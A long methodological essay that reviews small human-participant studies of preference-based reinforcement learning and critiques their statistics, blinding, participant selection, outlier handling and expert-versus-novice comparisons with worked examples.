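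The simulations give a rough idea of how likely five pairs were to detect a difference. With 30% wrong answers on the walking task, RIME scored 741 and PEBBLE 431, with standard deviations of 139 and 157 across five runs. The difference between two independent runs would have a standard deviation of √(139² + 157²), or 210 points, so d is 310 / 210 = 1.5. A t-test on five pairs would then have about 70% power. For the four-legged robot, the same calculation gives a d of 0.94 and 36% power. These figures are too high because they leave out variation between people. The walking result may also overstate RIME's advantage, since Cheng and colleagues compared different settings of RIME on that same task and error rate, and most of the settings they used performed best there.

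A single task is also a narrow test of a method that depends on spotting mistakes. Random mistakes stand out because they contradict the other answers. But if people consistently misjudge a certain kind of clip, the reward model may learn the misjudgement, and the filter will then treat those answers as correct. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, using simulated teachers whose mistakes depended on what the clips showed. Some of these teachers made more mistakes when the two clips were similar. RIME's performance fell sharply in some settings, and PbRL without a filter did better in most of them. On the walking task, however, RIME coped better with mistakes linked to the force in the robot's joints than with random ones. Each setting had only five runs, and real people may err in other ways, but the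 study is a good reason not to assume that RIME's success with the backflip carries over to other tasks.

### Five volunteers who could see the reward

Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, also compared a new method with PEBBLE using five people. Their method starts from a prior, a rough reward function that a programmer writes in advance, and learns a correction to it from people's choices. The agent's reward is the sum of the prior and the correction.

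Five volunteers answered questions about a simulated robot arm learning to open a window. Each run used 20 answers every 10,000 steps for the first 200,000 steps, or 400 in total, compared with 5,000 in the researchers' usual simulated setup. The new method learned faster and reached higher success rates than PEBBLE, but Cao and colleagues report no significance test for this comparison. The prior they used is also unclear, because one version of the paper names the distance between the robot's hand and the object, and another names the distance between the object and its target.

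Cao and colleagues describe no shuffling or blinding. They also displayed each clip's total reward above the video as a "soft reference". If this was the task's built-in reward, as it presumably was, a volunteer who picks the clip with the higher number gives the same answers as a simulated teacher. The experiment then partly repeats the simulation, which undermines the main reason for using people. The volunteers were asked to avoid ties, and the researchers write that the totals help when people don't know which clip is better, but those close cases are where unaided people would make the most mistakes.

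In their defence, Cao and colleagues argue that people do not judge by total reward alone, and give examples in which most people preferred the clip with the lower total. This is evidence that volunteers sometimes overrode the total they were shown, but it does not show how often they followed it. To measure its influence, researchers need a second group who can't see it.

In an experiment with routes on a grid map, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed one group the total reward of each route and hid it from another. Everyone had already learned the scoring rules, and nobody told the first group to use the totals. The first group's choices still fitted the totals better (p < 0.01, although the test counted answers instead of people). Reward models trained on those choices also led to near-optimal behaviour more often, except with the largest training sets, where both groups' models did equally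 well. Displaying the reward can therefore make PbRL look more effective than it would be with unaided people.

Volunteers saw the totals for both methods, so the display did not necessarily favour the new method over PEBBLE. If the totals prevented mistakes, they may have helped PEBBLE more and hidden part of the new method's benefit. In simulations on a button-pressing task with 10% wrong answers, the new method succeeded 99% of the time with one of its priors, while an existing algorithm succeeded 16% of the time. The study supports only the conclusion that the new method did better on the volunteers' task with a few hundred answers from people who could see the reward.

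### Five people or five seeds

Cao and colleagues plot the average success rate "across 5 seeds" for each method. Each of their five volunteers may have trained one agent per method, as in the RIME experiment, but the researchers don't say who labelled which run, so the five seeds may not represent five people.

If each volunteer labelled for a different seed, the spread between runs includes differences between both people and seeds, so it is a fair guide to what might happen with a new person and a new run. If the volunteers shared the labelling of every run, all five runs would reflect the same mix of people, and the spread would show only the effect of the seed.

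Suppose again that people and seeds each contribute a standard deviation of 100 points, and that sharing a run averages the volunteers' effects. The standard error calculated from the spread between runs would be √(2 × 100² / 5), or 63 points, but the true standard error of the average benefit for people in general would be √(100² / 5 + 2 × 100² / 5), or 77 points. Reporting the results separately for each volunteer would have settled the question.

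### Bias and imprecision

Bias is an error that would remain in the average if researchers repeated a study many times. Imprecision is the variation from one repetition to the next. Blinding and interleaving reduce bias, while imprecision falls as researchers add people. If each person's difference has standard deviation σ, the typical (root-mean-square) error of a study with n people is

√(bias² + σ² / n)

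The table uses the standard deviation of 173 points from the earlier example with one run per method, and a hypothetical bias of 50 points in favour of the new method. The last column assumes that the two methods are equally good and that the researcher uses a t-test.

| People | Bias | Typical error | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | 77 points | 5% |
| 5 | 50 points | 92 points | 8% |
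| 50 | none | 24 points | 5% |
| 50 | 50 points | 56 points | 52% |

The bias makes little difference with five people because the estimate is so imprecise, but with fifty it produces a false positive about half the time. Blinding is therefore even more important in large studies than in small ones.

With fifty volunteers, Cao and colleagues would have had a much more precise estimate of how the methods compare when people can see the reward, but still no direct evidence about people who can't. The RIME experiment's comparison is fair, but its estimate is imprecise. The shuffling required no extra answers because each agent needed its own anyway, but halving the imprecision would take twenty students instead of five.

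## Seven novices per task: ratings against preferences

*Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares two kinds of question, whereas the two experiments with five people compared algorithms that ask the same kind. In the usual preference method, a participant watches two clips and picks the better one. In the paper's new method, the participant watches a single clip and rates it, in this study as either "good" or "bad".

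Twenty novices took part. Seven taught Cheetah, a simulated two-legged robot, to run to the right as fast as possible. Another seven taught Swimmer, a snake-like robot, to swim, and six taught Hopper to do a backflip. Each participant used both methods on one robot, for 30 minutes each, with a ten-minute break between them. Everyone first watched videos of good and bad behaviour and could practise if they wanted to. After each half hour, the agent continued training without the participant until it reached four million time steps.

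White and colleagues randomised the order of the methods, but random orders can be quite uneven in a group this small. If a coin toss decided each person's order, there was a 1 in 8 chance that at least six of the seven people on a task started with the same method. If we again assume that practice adds 50 points to the second method's score, a six-to-one split would give one method an advantage of 5/7 × 50 = 36 points from practice alone. Alternating the order from one participant to the next would have limited this advantage to 7 points.

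### How a rating trains the reward model

A preference shows which of two clips is better, but not whether either is any good. Early in training, both are often terrible, and a participant can say so with a rating but not with a preference. Ratings can also carry more information per answer if there are several classes, ranging from "very bad" to "very good". With only two classes, a rating carries at most one bit, the same as a choice between two clips.

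To learn from ratings, the reward model adds up its predicted reward for each clip and rescales the totals so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. It then sets a boundary between "bad" and "good" that matches the participant's own proportions. If someone has called 60 of 100 clips bad, the boundary lies halfway between the 60th and 61st lowest totals. With two classes, White and colleagues' formula for the probability of each rating simplifies to

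P("good") = exp(kR) / (exp(kR) + exp(kb))

where R is the clip's rescaled total, b is the boundary, and k is a constant that is larger when the model expects fewer careless ratings. If k is 30, b is 0.60 and R is 0.65, the probability of "good" is 0.82.

This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with an imaginary clip at the boundary in place of the second clip. A rating is therefore a comparison with the participant's own standard. The boundary adapts to each person, so differences in strictness between participants matter little. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) found such differences with a later rating method, R4. A standard that changes during the session is a bigger problem. A participant who has watched the robot improve for twenty minutes may call a clip bad that would have seemed good at the start. White and colleagues list inconsistent ratings as an open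 challenge.

### Labelling speed

The study's best-supported claim is that people give ratings faster than preferences. Participants averaged 14.03 ratings or 8.7 preferences per minute, which comes to about 421 ratings or 261 preferences in half an hour. The difference was largest for Cheetah, where a preference took more than twice as long as a rating. White and colleagues attribute this mainly to pairs of clips that looked very similar.

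All 20 participants contributed to this result. A paired t-test on 20 people has 80% power to detect a d of about 0.66. With seven people, d would have to be twice as large. White and colleagues report no significance tests, but participants gave more ratings than preferences on all three tasks, and the overall difference is large, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

But the advantage depends on whether one counts judgments or clips. Each preference involves two clips, so participants judged 17.4 clips per minute with preferences and only 14 with ratings. This helps to explain an apparent conflict with *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014), which found that comparing was faster than scoring. It reports seven online experiments, each with 100 people randomly assigned either to give numerical answers or to compare items in pairs. Comparing took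 less time in all seven. In one, people took a median of 185 seconds to score the relevance of twenty images from 0 to 100, and 105 seconds to compare the images in pairs. If each image appeared in one pair, that is 9.3 seconds per score and 10.5 seconds per comparison, so a single comparison took slightly longer there too.

Comparisons also ranked the items correctly more often than scores did, or produced less disagreement where there was no right answer. A quick "good" or "bad" may therefore be less useful for training the reward model than a slower comparison. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) cites White and colleagues as saying that ratings can be cheaper and easier, but it doesn't treat ratings as a replacement for comparisons. Its algorithm uses ratings to find the promising candidates and comparisons to rank them, and lets the researcher set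 a different cost and accuracy for each method.

### Workload

The evidence on workload is weaker but still useful. After using each method, participants rated their mental demand, success, effort and frustration. At the end, they chose between the methods on five questions. They found giving preferences more demanding and frustrating, and felt more successful with ratings. They were evenly divided on which method they liked more.

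White and colleagues consider this last answer less informative because liking is subjective, and they mention one participant who liked preferences more because he or she found them more challenging. But frustration is subjective too, and discounting one question after seeing that its answer differs from the others makes the results look more consistent than they were.

Like the speed comparison, the questionnaire benefits from having 20 people who each tried both methods. White and colleagues report only the medians and quartiles of the answers, which are not enough for a test. The number of people who chose each option would have been more useful. For example, if each of the 20 had picked one method as more demanding, at least 15 would have had to pick the same one for a two-sided sign test to be significant at the 5% level.

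The result also applies only to ratings with two classes, which are probably the easiest kind to give. In earlier runs with an author as the rater, using three to seven classes produced a better Cheetah agent than using two. If researchers use more classes to improve the agent, the raters' workload may fall by less.

### Learning curves and error bars

The claim about final performance has the least support. White and colleagues write that ratings performed "similarly to or better than" preferences. They describe the two methods as similar on Cheetah, so "better" presumably refers to Swimmer. Each result comes from only seven people, which is too few to reliably detect anything but a very large difference, or to show that two methods perform equally well.

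The curves show the average score at each point in training, with error bars of one standard error on either side. Many readers will take such bars for a range that almost certainly contains the true average. If the scores follow a bell curve, the range contains it 68% of the time in large samples, but only 64% of the time with seven people and 58% with three. The figure for three people is easy to check, because the probability that a t statistic based on three observations lies between −1 and 1 is exactly 1/√3. Motulsky (2014), in *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics*, gives the same figure and recommends showing the raw data or a 95% confidence interval instead. For a 95% interval, the bars would have to be 2.4 times as long with seven people and 4.3 times as long with three. (*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a guide to running such experiments,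 also warns that standard errors look too precise. One of its captions equates them with a 50% interval for ten runs, but the correct figure is about 66%.)

Longer error bars would still not show which method is better, because each participant used both. In the fictional study of seven people, the old method averaged 400 with a standard error of 30, and the new one averaged 460 with a standard error of 25. The bars would run from 370 to 430 and from 435 to 485. The plot would look the same whether the scores came from seven people who used both methods (p = 0.046) or from fourteen people who each used one (p = 0.15).

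*Standard errors and confidence intervals in within-subjects designs* gives a rule of thumb for separate groups of at least ten people: two averages differ significantly if they are more than about three standard errors apart. No such rule works for paired data, because the error bars don't show how each person's two scores are related. White and colleagues could have plotted the average difference between a participant's two agents, with its confidence interval.

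### One failed run

One participant's rating run on Cheetah ended with a score below −10. All the other runs, with either method, ended above zero, usually above 20.

One failure can greatly change an average of seven. If six agents scored 30 and the seventh scored −12, the average would be 24 instead of 30, and the standard error would be 6 points instead of zero. This was a real problem for White and colleagues, since one bad run could hide a benefit seen by the other six participants. They suggested that some participants might not have understood the task, and that it might be more meaningful to look at those who performed reasonably well. They replotted the curves for only the "top 3" participants on each of Cheetah and Swimmer. In these plots, agents trained on ratings consistently did better and learned faster than those trained on preferences.

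The participant may have misunderstood the goal, but would then probably have done badly with both methods, and their preference run ended above zero. Perhaps they started with ratings and only understood the task later, or mixed up the "good" and "bad" buttons. Cheetah's reward increases with speed to the right, so a clearly negative score may mean the robot had learned to run left, which would fit either explanation.

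The failure may also have come from an unlucky random seed. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), researchers trained a simulated cheetah ten times, changing only the seed, and divided the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016). If a seed caused the failure, the failure is part of how the rating method performs and belongs in its average.

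Even if the participant misunderstood the task, that would justify removing only one person from the Cheetah results. The second analysis removed four of the seven participants from both the Cheetah and Swimmer results, although White and colleagues reported no such failure for Swimmer.

### Why the top three are a biased sample

Choosing participants by their results favours the method with more variable scores. Suppose scores with both methods are normally distributed with the same mean, but rating scores have 1.5 times the standard deviation of preference scores. The best of seven scores is on average 1.35 standard deviations above the mean, the second best 0.76 and the third best 0.35, so the top three average 0.82. Measured in standard deviations of the preference scores, the top three rating scores average 1.5 × 0.82 = 1.23 above the mean, so ratings appear 0.41 standard deviations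 better even though the means are equal.

This calculation assumes that researchers pick the top three separately for each method, so the two curves may come from different people. White and colleagues don't say whether they did this or how they ranked the participants. The table shows the bias for four ways of choosing participants, assuming the two methods are equally good on average and each person's two scores have a correlation of 0.5. The bias is measured in standard deviations of the preference scores, and positive numbers favour ratings.

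| How researchers pick the top three | Bias if both methods vary equally | Bias if ratings vary 1.5 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Separately for each method | 0 | +0.41 |
| By each person's two scores added together | 0 | +0.47 |
| By rating score | +0.41 | +0.82 |
| By preference score | −0.41 | −0.21 |

Using the same three people for both methods does not solve the problem, because if rating scores vary more, a person with a high total is likely to have had a particularly high rating score. Ranking people by one method's score is worse. It selects people who were lucky with that method, which favors that method even when both methods' scores vary equally.

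The bias can arise even if scores don't follow a bell curve. Suppose a method usually trains an agent that scores 40, but one time in seven trains one that scores −12, for an average of 32.6. A second method that always scores 33 is slightly better on average and far more reliable. In a typical group of seven, however, the first method's top three agents would all score 40, making it look clearly better.

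Selecting the top three of seven people also makes the results look more precise, because their scores are closer together. If scores are normally distributed, the standard error of the mean is typically about 0.58 standard deviations for three people chosen at random and about 0.35 for the top three. The standard error for all seven is slightly higher, at 0.38.

The Hopper result has a similar weakness. The simulator has no built-in reward for a backflip, so White and colleagues compared videos of the best agent from each method and judged that the one trained with ratings was closer to the flip they wanted. The best of six normally distributed scores is on average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, so variability matters even more here than in the top three. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) argues that training an agent N times and keeping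 the best is a different algorithm, and that the best of N runs is only one observation of it. By that standard, even if a user would also train several agents and keep the best, the six Hopper participants provide a single comparison between the methods.

### Other ways to handle a failed run

Statisticians disagree about some ways of excluding outliers. André (2022), in *Outlier Exclusion Procedures Must be Blind to the Researcher's Hypothesis*, showed that removing extreme values separately within each condition produces too many false positives, and argued for applying one rule to all the data. Karch (2024), in *Outliers May Not Be Automatically Removed*, found that this causes problems too. In one of his simulations, with 250 observations and a real difference between the groups, removing values more than two standard deviations from the overall mean shrank the estimated difference by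 18%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 56% of the time. *The Appropriateness of Outlier Exclusion Approaches Depends on the Expected Contamination*, a reply to André, defends exclusion within conditions for some kinds of faulty data. None of these arguments would justify keeping only the best three of seven.

Karch's distinction between errors and outliers is more helpful for the Cheetah run. An error is a value researchers know to be wrong, for example because someone misunderstood the instructions, and they should correct or remove it. An outlier is a value far from the others, which is no reason to remove it. The low score alone isn't enough to tell which this was, but the participant's ratings might be. If the participant mostly rated clips with high built-in reward "bad" and those with low reward "good", confusion is a much better explanation than an unlucky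 seed.

It is better to catch such confusion before the experiment. White and colleagues offered practice on request, and could have made it a test for everyone. If the test used ten clips that were obviously good or bad, a participant who got at least nine right would almost certainly have understood the task, since someone guessing has about a 1% chance of passing (11/1,024). Anyone who failed could hear the instructions again. The researchers would not yet have seen any results, so the test could not favour either method.

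*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a practical guide, recommends writing down any exclusion rule before the experiment, never excluding a run because of its score, and reporting how many runs were lost. In a paired study, the rule should remove both of a person's runs. If exclusions noticeably change the main result, the guide recommends reporting the result with and without them.

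Researchers can also keep every participant and use a summary that a single extreme value can't dominate. If participant 4 in the fictional study had scored 400 points lower with the new method, instead of 40, the average benefit would fall from 60 points to 9. The trimmed mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest differences and averages the other five, would be 62 points in both cases. Trimming drops the same number of values from each end, so researchers can't use it to remove only the inconvenient results, and tests based on trimmed means account for the trimming. Karch recommends such a test as the default for comparing two groups that may contain outliers.

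A trimmed mean describes typical performance, so it can hide occasional bad failures. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of agents that learned to jump off a cliff every time, and warns that leaving them out ignores the algorithm's shortcomings. Researchers should therefore report the number of failures separately. On Cheetah, one of seven rating runs failed and none of the seven preference runs did. The 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is 0.4% to 58% for ratings and 0 to 41% for preferences, so the study can't show whether ratings fail more often. A method that fails 5% of the time has a 70% chance of no failures in seven runs.

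White and colleagues followed some of this advice. They presented the results for all seven participants before those for the top three, described the failed run, and published the learning curve of every Cheetah and Swimmer run in an appendix. Readers need those curves to check how much the comparison depends on one person. If they can match each participant's two curves, they can also calculate the paired differences in final score.

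## One participant who knows the domain

In White and colleagues' study, one author who knew the domain also trained Cheetah and Swimmer agents using ratings and using preferences, with one run per method on each robot. Ratings did better on both robots, and White and colleagues conclude that ratings can outperform preferences "regardless of the user's environment domain knowledge". With either method, the author's agents did better than the novices' agents did on average.

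This evidence is four runs by one person. If the two methods were equally good and the two robots gave independent results, ratings would do better on both robots one time in four. The ratings curve stayed ahead during training, but all the points on a learning curve come from the same run, so a long lead counts as one observation. On Cheetah, the novices' average for ratings includes the run that ended below −10, so one unlucky or confused novice accounts for part of the gap between novices and expert.

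The author may also have had more practice with one of the methods. An author was the rater in 21 earlier Cheetah runs, three for each number of rating classes from two to eight. If the same author did the later comparison, that person knew the rating method far better than any novice, and perhaps better than the preference method.

### Four tasks and one labeller

*Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) relied more heavily on one participant who knew the domain. Its method trains the reward model on earlier tasks, so the model needs only a few answers to adapt to a new one. With simulated teachers, the method solved most robot-arm tasks with a twentieth of the answers that PEBBLE originally used.

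The main human results come from one person who knew PbRL and both sets of benchmark tasks. The tasks, in order, were moving a point to a target, guiding a jointed arm to a target, closing a window and closing a door. On each task, the participant trained four agents in parallel, two with the new method and two with PEBBLE. The sessions took about 22, 28, 45 and 60 minutes.

The new method did better on the two target tasks. PEBBLE failed completely at closing the window but made real progress on the door task, where Hejna and Sadigh think pretraining held their method back. Training the agents in parallel kept the labeller's practice and fatigue about equal for both methods, as in the RIME experiment. The fixed task order makes it harder to compare tasks, because the labeller had more experience by the door task. Hejna and Sadigh do not mention hiding from the labeller which agent a clip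 came from.

The participant could also skip a question, though it still counted towards the budget. The program picks pairs of clips on which several reward models disagree, and the two clips often look the same to a person. On the harder tasks, the participant skipped fewer questions with the new method and agreed with the built-in reward more often. Pretrained agents start handling the objects earlier, which probably makes their clips easier to tell apart.

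A novice might guess on questions that this participant skipped. Since more of the difficult questions came from PEBBLE, guessing would probably hurt PEBBLE more, so using a participant who knows the domain may understate the new method's advantage for novices.

Three more people, all familiar with robot learning, repeated the jointed-arm task, giving 48 answers per agent. The new method did better for all four participants, but a two-sided sign test on four people can't produce a p-value below 2/16, or 0.125. The paper is also inconsistent about the number of agents, with one appendix giving one per method for each user and another giving two.

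Hejna and Sadigh report that performance began to decline when fewer than 75% of a user's answers matched the built-in reward. This threshold is based on very few agents, and low agreement may be a result of poor performance as well as a cause, because a poor agent produces clips that are hard to judge. None of the four users was a novice, so the experiment provides little evidence of how often novices would fall below the threshold.

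### What a familiar participant brings

Someone who knows the task should make fewer mistakes, which helps both methods. If mistakes are independent, an answer from a person who is right 95% of the time carries at most 0.71 bits of information, compared with 0.19 bits from a person who is right 75% of the time. At those rates, 48 answers from the more accurate person can carry about as much information as 180 from the other.

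However, the two methods may not benefit equally. RIME is designed to cope with wrong answers, so its advantage over PEBBLE should shrink if the labeller makes very few. The effect of mistakes also depends on the task. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) estimates that its human labellers made mistakes in 5 to 10% of their answers. When simulated teachers made mistakes at those rates, performance changed little in most games, but agents did much worse at Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare.

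A familiar participant may also know the task's built-in reward. Like the totals that Cao and colleagues showed their volunteers, this knowledge should raise the scores of both methods but makes the experiment more like a simulation. Even experts, however, do not reproduce the reward exactly. In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) labelled all the clips themselves. They described themselves as "very familiar" with the tasks but still disagreed with a simulated teacher on many pairs. In a maze, for example, they considered which way the agent was heading, which the simulated teacher ignored.

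Knowing how the algorithm learns is more likely to favour one method. White and colleagues point out that a person can encourage the agent to explore by giving high ratings to clips of rare situations. An author would know this trick, but few novices would think of it. It is also harder to use with preferences, because the labeller can only favour a rare clip over the one shown beside it.

The formula inside the reward model matters for the same reason. Most methods assume people prefer the clip with the higher total reward, but some assume they prefer the clip with better decisions. Suppose a car earns 1 point for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. In one clip it collects coins while driving away from the destination, and in another it drives straight towards the destination without collecting any. The first clip has the higher total reward, but the second shows better decisions.

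Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people to judge clips by one of these standards, and the participants' answers then followed it closely. An author who knows which standard the new method assumes could do the same without training. This would help RIME and PEBBLE alike, because both use total reward, but it could distort a comparison between methods with different formulas. In a follow-up experiment, however, people who had learned one of the standards did not apply it successfully to a new task, possibly because the training had tired them.

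Finally, an author has a stake in the outcome, which favours the new method even if the author doesn't cheat. When two clips are nearly equal, a little more patience with one method's questions may be enough to bias the comparison. Cheng and colleagues prevented this by shuffling the clips from both methods. White and colleagues could not have blinded their expert, because anyone answering a question can see whether it asks for a rating or a preference. Even when clips are shuffled, an author may recognise an agent by its behaviour, for instance because a pretrained robot arm reaches for the window handle much sooner.

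Kim and colleagues avoided most of this problem by labelling recorded clips once and training three kinds of reward model on the same labels, so they could not label more carefully for one model than for another. In four maze tasks, agents trained with the new model scored 49 on average, compared with 20 and 24 for the two older models and 59 for agents trained on the built-in reward. They may still have judged clips in a way that suited their own model, which gives more weight to key moments. When they compared the trained agents by eye, they hid which model had trained each one.

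### How one person changes an average

Suppose six novices each train an agent with both methods, and the new method's advantage, in points, is 2, −1, 1, 0, 3 and −2. The average is 0.5. A seventh participant, who knows the domain, does the same and gets an advantage of 12.

| | Six novices | Novices and familiar participant |
|---|---|---|
| Average advantage | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| Median advantage | 0.5 | 1 |
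| Standard deviation | 1.9 | 4.7 |
| t statistic | 0.65 | 1.21 |
| p-value | 0.54 | 0.27 |

One person has more than quadrupled the average, although the new method did no better for any of the novices than before. The result is far from significant because the same score also increases the standard deviation. With these six novices, no score from a seventh person could make the t-test significant. The t statistic is highest when the seventh person's advantage is 6.3 points, but it is then only 1.26, and significance requires 2.447. As the advantage grows further, t falls towards 1.

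A reader who sees only the average of 2.1 would misjudge what a novice can expect. The p-value would not correct this, but a plot of the seven differences would.

A less extreme participant can distort the test more. In the earlier fictional study of seven people, the new method's average advantage was 60 points, with a p-value of 0.046. Suppose participant 1, who had the largest advantage (150 points), was an author. Without them, the average falls to 45 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from −12 to 102, and the p-value rises to 0.10. The claim of a significant benefit would depend on including the author.

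### Comparing one person with a small group

Researchers may want to know whether the familiar participant really differs from the novices. Neuropsychologists have a similar problem when they compare one patient with a few healthy people, and in 1998 John Crawford and David Howell proposed a modified t-test for this purpose. If x is the single person's score, and the n people in the group have mean m and standard deviation s, the test statistic is

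t = (x − m) / (s × √((n + 1) / n))

with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The square root allows for error in the group's mean, and the t distribution allows for error in its standard deviation. For six novices, the cut-off is 2.571 × √(7/6), so the familiar participant must lie at least 2.8 standard deviations from the novices' mean to differ significantly.

In the first example, the statistic is (12 − 0.5) / (1.87 × 1.08) = 5.7, which gives a p-value of 0.002. The participant who knows the domain clearly differs from the novices. With only six novices, treating their standard deviation as if it were known exactly and using the usual cut-off of 1.96 standard deviations would give false positives 13% of the time instead of 5%.

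The test has little power, however. With six novices, it has an 80% chance of detecting a familiar participant only if that person's true advantage over the novices' mean is at least about 3.8 standard deviations. Recruiting more novices lowers the cut-off for significance to 2.4 standard deviations with ten and 2.1 with twenty, but never below 1.96, because there is still only one familiar participant.

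A non-significant result is therefore a poor reason to pool all the participants. In the second example, the author's advantage of 150 points is only 1.9 standard deviations above the mean of the other six (p = 0.13), yet removing the author changes the study's conclusion.

A significant result shows that this person's outcome is unusual, but not that expertise caused it. The author may instead have had a lucky random seed, been more patient, or wanted the new method to win.

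### Does expertise change a method's advantage?

Suppose novices score 400 on average with the old method and 460 with the new one. An expert who scores 600 and 660 does much better than the novices with both methods, but the new method's advantage is still 60 points. If the expert instead scores 600 and 750, the advantage is 150 points, 90 more than for novices. Statisticians call this difference between the two advantages an interaction between expertise and method.

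Saying that a method works better for experts, or that it works equally well for everyone, is a claim about an interaction between method and expertise. White and colleagues' "regardless" could mean only that ratings sometimes do better with both kinds of user, which is consistent with their results. If it means that expertise makes no difference to the size of the advantage, a study with one expert cannot support it.

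To estimate an interaction, researchers need to know how much the advantage varies among both experts and novices, but they can't measure variation among experts with only one. They can use the Crawford-Howell test if they assume that experts vary as much as novices do. Even with that assumption, a 90% confidence interval for the difference between one expert and six novices extends 2.2 standard deviations in each direction. If the expert's advantage exactly matched the novices' average, the researchers could rule out only very large effects of expertise.

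A study with several experts can compare them with novices, but that comparison takes many more people than testing the method itself. Suppose the new method's advantage is 1 standard deviation for novices and 0.5 for experts. A study with a mixed group of about 16 people would have an 80% chance of showing that the new method is better on average. Researchers would need 64 novices and 64 experts, or 128 people, for the same chance of showing that the advantage differs between the two groups.

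The correct test compares the experts' differences directly with the novices' differences. Testing the two groups separately is not enough, because chance alone can make the result significant in only one of two small studies.

The scale of measurement can also create an interaction. If the highest possible score is 700 and an expert gets 680 with the old method, the new method can add at most 20 points. Researchers should therefore report the scores with both methods, not only the advantage.

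Studies that recruit only experts can't detect an interaction between expertise and method either. All ten participants in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) had at least a year of experience with reinforcement learning, so the results show how experts vary but not whether novices would benefit as much.

### Evidence on experts and novices

Balsells, Torne and colleagues (2023) made the most direct comparison in *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback*. They trained a simulated agent to cross four rooms, using answers from four sources.

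| Source of answers | People | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 66 | 445 |
| Experts from outside the project | 29 | 752 |
| One novice, an acquaintance of the authors | 1 | 327 |
| One expert who knew the project and algorithm well | 1 | 341 |

Balsells and colleagues conclude that feedback from non-experts did not make the agent worse. Including outside experts is useful because they had the relevant knowledge but no obvious stake in the result. If they had done as badly as the novices while the insider did much better, general expertise could not have explained the insider's success.

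But the experiment was unlikely to reveal an effect of expertise. People only had to say which of two positions was closer to a goal, which requires no knowledge of robotics. The algorithm used their answers to decide where to explore, and its designers built it to tolerate mistakes. The researchers excluded 12 of the 78 crowd workers for failing test questions, and the outside experts gave 69% more answers than the remaining 66. The researchers pooled each group's answers, so the 66 workers do not provide 66 independent results. People trained agents with only one method, so the experiment cannot show whether expertise changes that method's advantage over another.

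Good instructions may close much of the gap between novices and experts. For *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) hired about 100 people with no experience of reinforcement learning or robotics. They compared a few of these workers' answers with their own on a simulated left turn in traffic. Agreement rose when the workers saw five worked examples with explanations, and rose again, to 98%, when the researchers also checked answers during labelling and discarded those from workers who did badly on questions with known answers. Part of the second increase comes from removing people who disagreed with the experts.

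Agents trained on the workers' answers also did well, succeeding 71% of the time on average across three driving tasks. The average was 63% with a simulated teacher and 70% with a reward function that the researchers had carefully written by hand. Each task had only three runs, so the small differences between these averages mean little, but they give no sign that novices are poor teachers.

Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, surveyed 62 people and asked about their expertise. On a pendulum-balancing task, people at all levels of expertise generally preferred the clips with higher built-in reward. Answers from people with reinforcement learning experience seemed somewhat less variable, though Bewley and Lecue report no test of this. They combined everyone's answers into one reward function for each task,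 so the study does not show whether experts would have trained better agents.

In the same paper, one participant trained agents live on two tasks, and the agents learned to exploit flaws in the reward. On each task, a second run spread the same number of answers over more of the training and produced a much better agent. Bewley and Lecue plausibly attribute this to the new schedule, but the participant's growing familiarity with the task could also explain it. The participant had already had up to an hour's practice on the task by then, and a study with one person and a fixed order can't separate the two explanations.

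*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests one method with human answers on seven datasets. For three walking and hopping datasets, it reuses expert answers, which Kim and colleagues gave for their own paper three years earlier. For four robot-arm tasks, it uses four new participants with no background in robotics. Compared with a simulated teacher, the experts' answers lowered the average score by 6.9 points and the novices' answers lowered it by 0.4. The two groups worked on different tasks, so this difference doesn't show that novices are better teachers. The published standard deviations describe variation across five random seeds, not across labellers.

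If several papers test their methods on Kim and colleagues' recorded answers, their results all depend on the habits of the same few people. Agreement between those papers is then weaker evidence than if each had recruited its own participants.

Studies of language models find clearer disagreement between experts and others, but the judgements they involve are less like choosing between two clips of a robot. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), trained in-house annotators and members of the public compared the same pairs of chatbot answers. GPT-4 then judged 85 cases, chosen mainly because the groups had disagreed. It agreed with the trained annotators in 64% of cases and with the public in 44%. This suggests that the training made a difference, but GPT-4 is not an impartial measure of quality and may simply share the trained annotators' standards.

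Even measuring one person's accuracy takes many answers. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) estimates that an expert would have to check a few hundred of an annotator's answers to judge their quality reliably, and more when the choices are close. By a rough calculation for PbRL, if an expert is right 90% of the time and a novice 80%, researchers need about 200 answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 48 answers each, as on Hejna and Sadigh's jointed-arm task, the expected 10-percentage-point difference is only 1.4 standard errors.

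### What one expert can establish

One expert is enough to show that something is possible. Kim and colleagues used 300 answers to train a simulated one-legged robot to do a double backflip. Whoever gave the answers, this shows that 300 can be enough. Hejna and Sadigh likewise showed that a person can teach a robot arm to close a window with a manageable number of answers. Neither result shows how often a new user would succeed.

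An expert's failure can also be informative. If someone who knows the task and the algorithm can't train a working agent in several attempts, a novice giving the same number of answers will probably struggle too. PEBBLE's failure to close the window is weak evidence of this kind because it comes from only two runs.

Before the main study, an expert can also find confusing instructions and questions that no one can answer, such as pairs of identical clips. Researchers can fix these problems before recruiting participants, and leave the expert's trial results out of the comparison.

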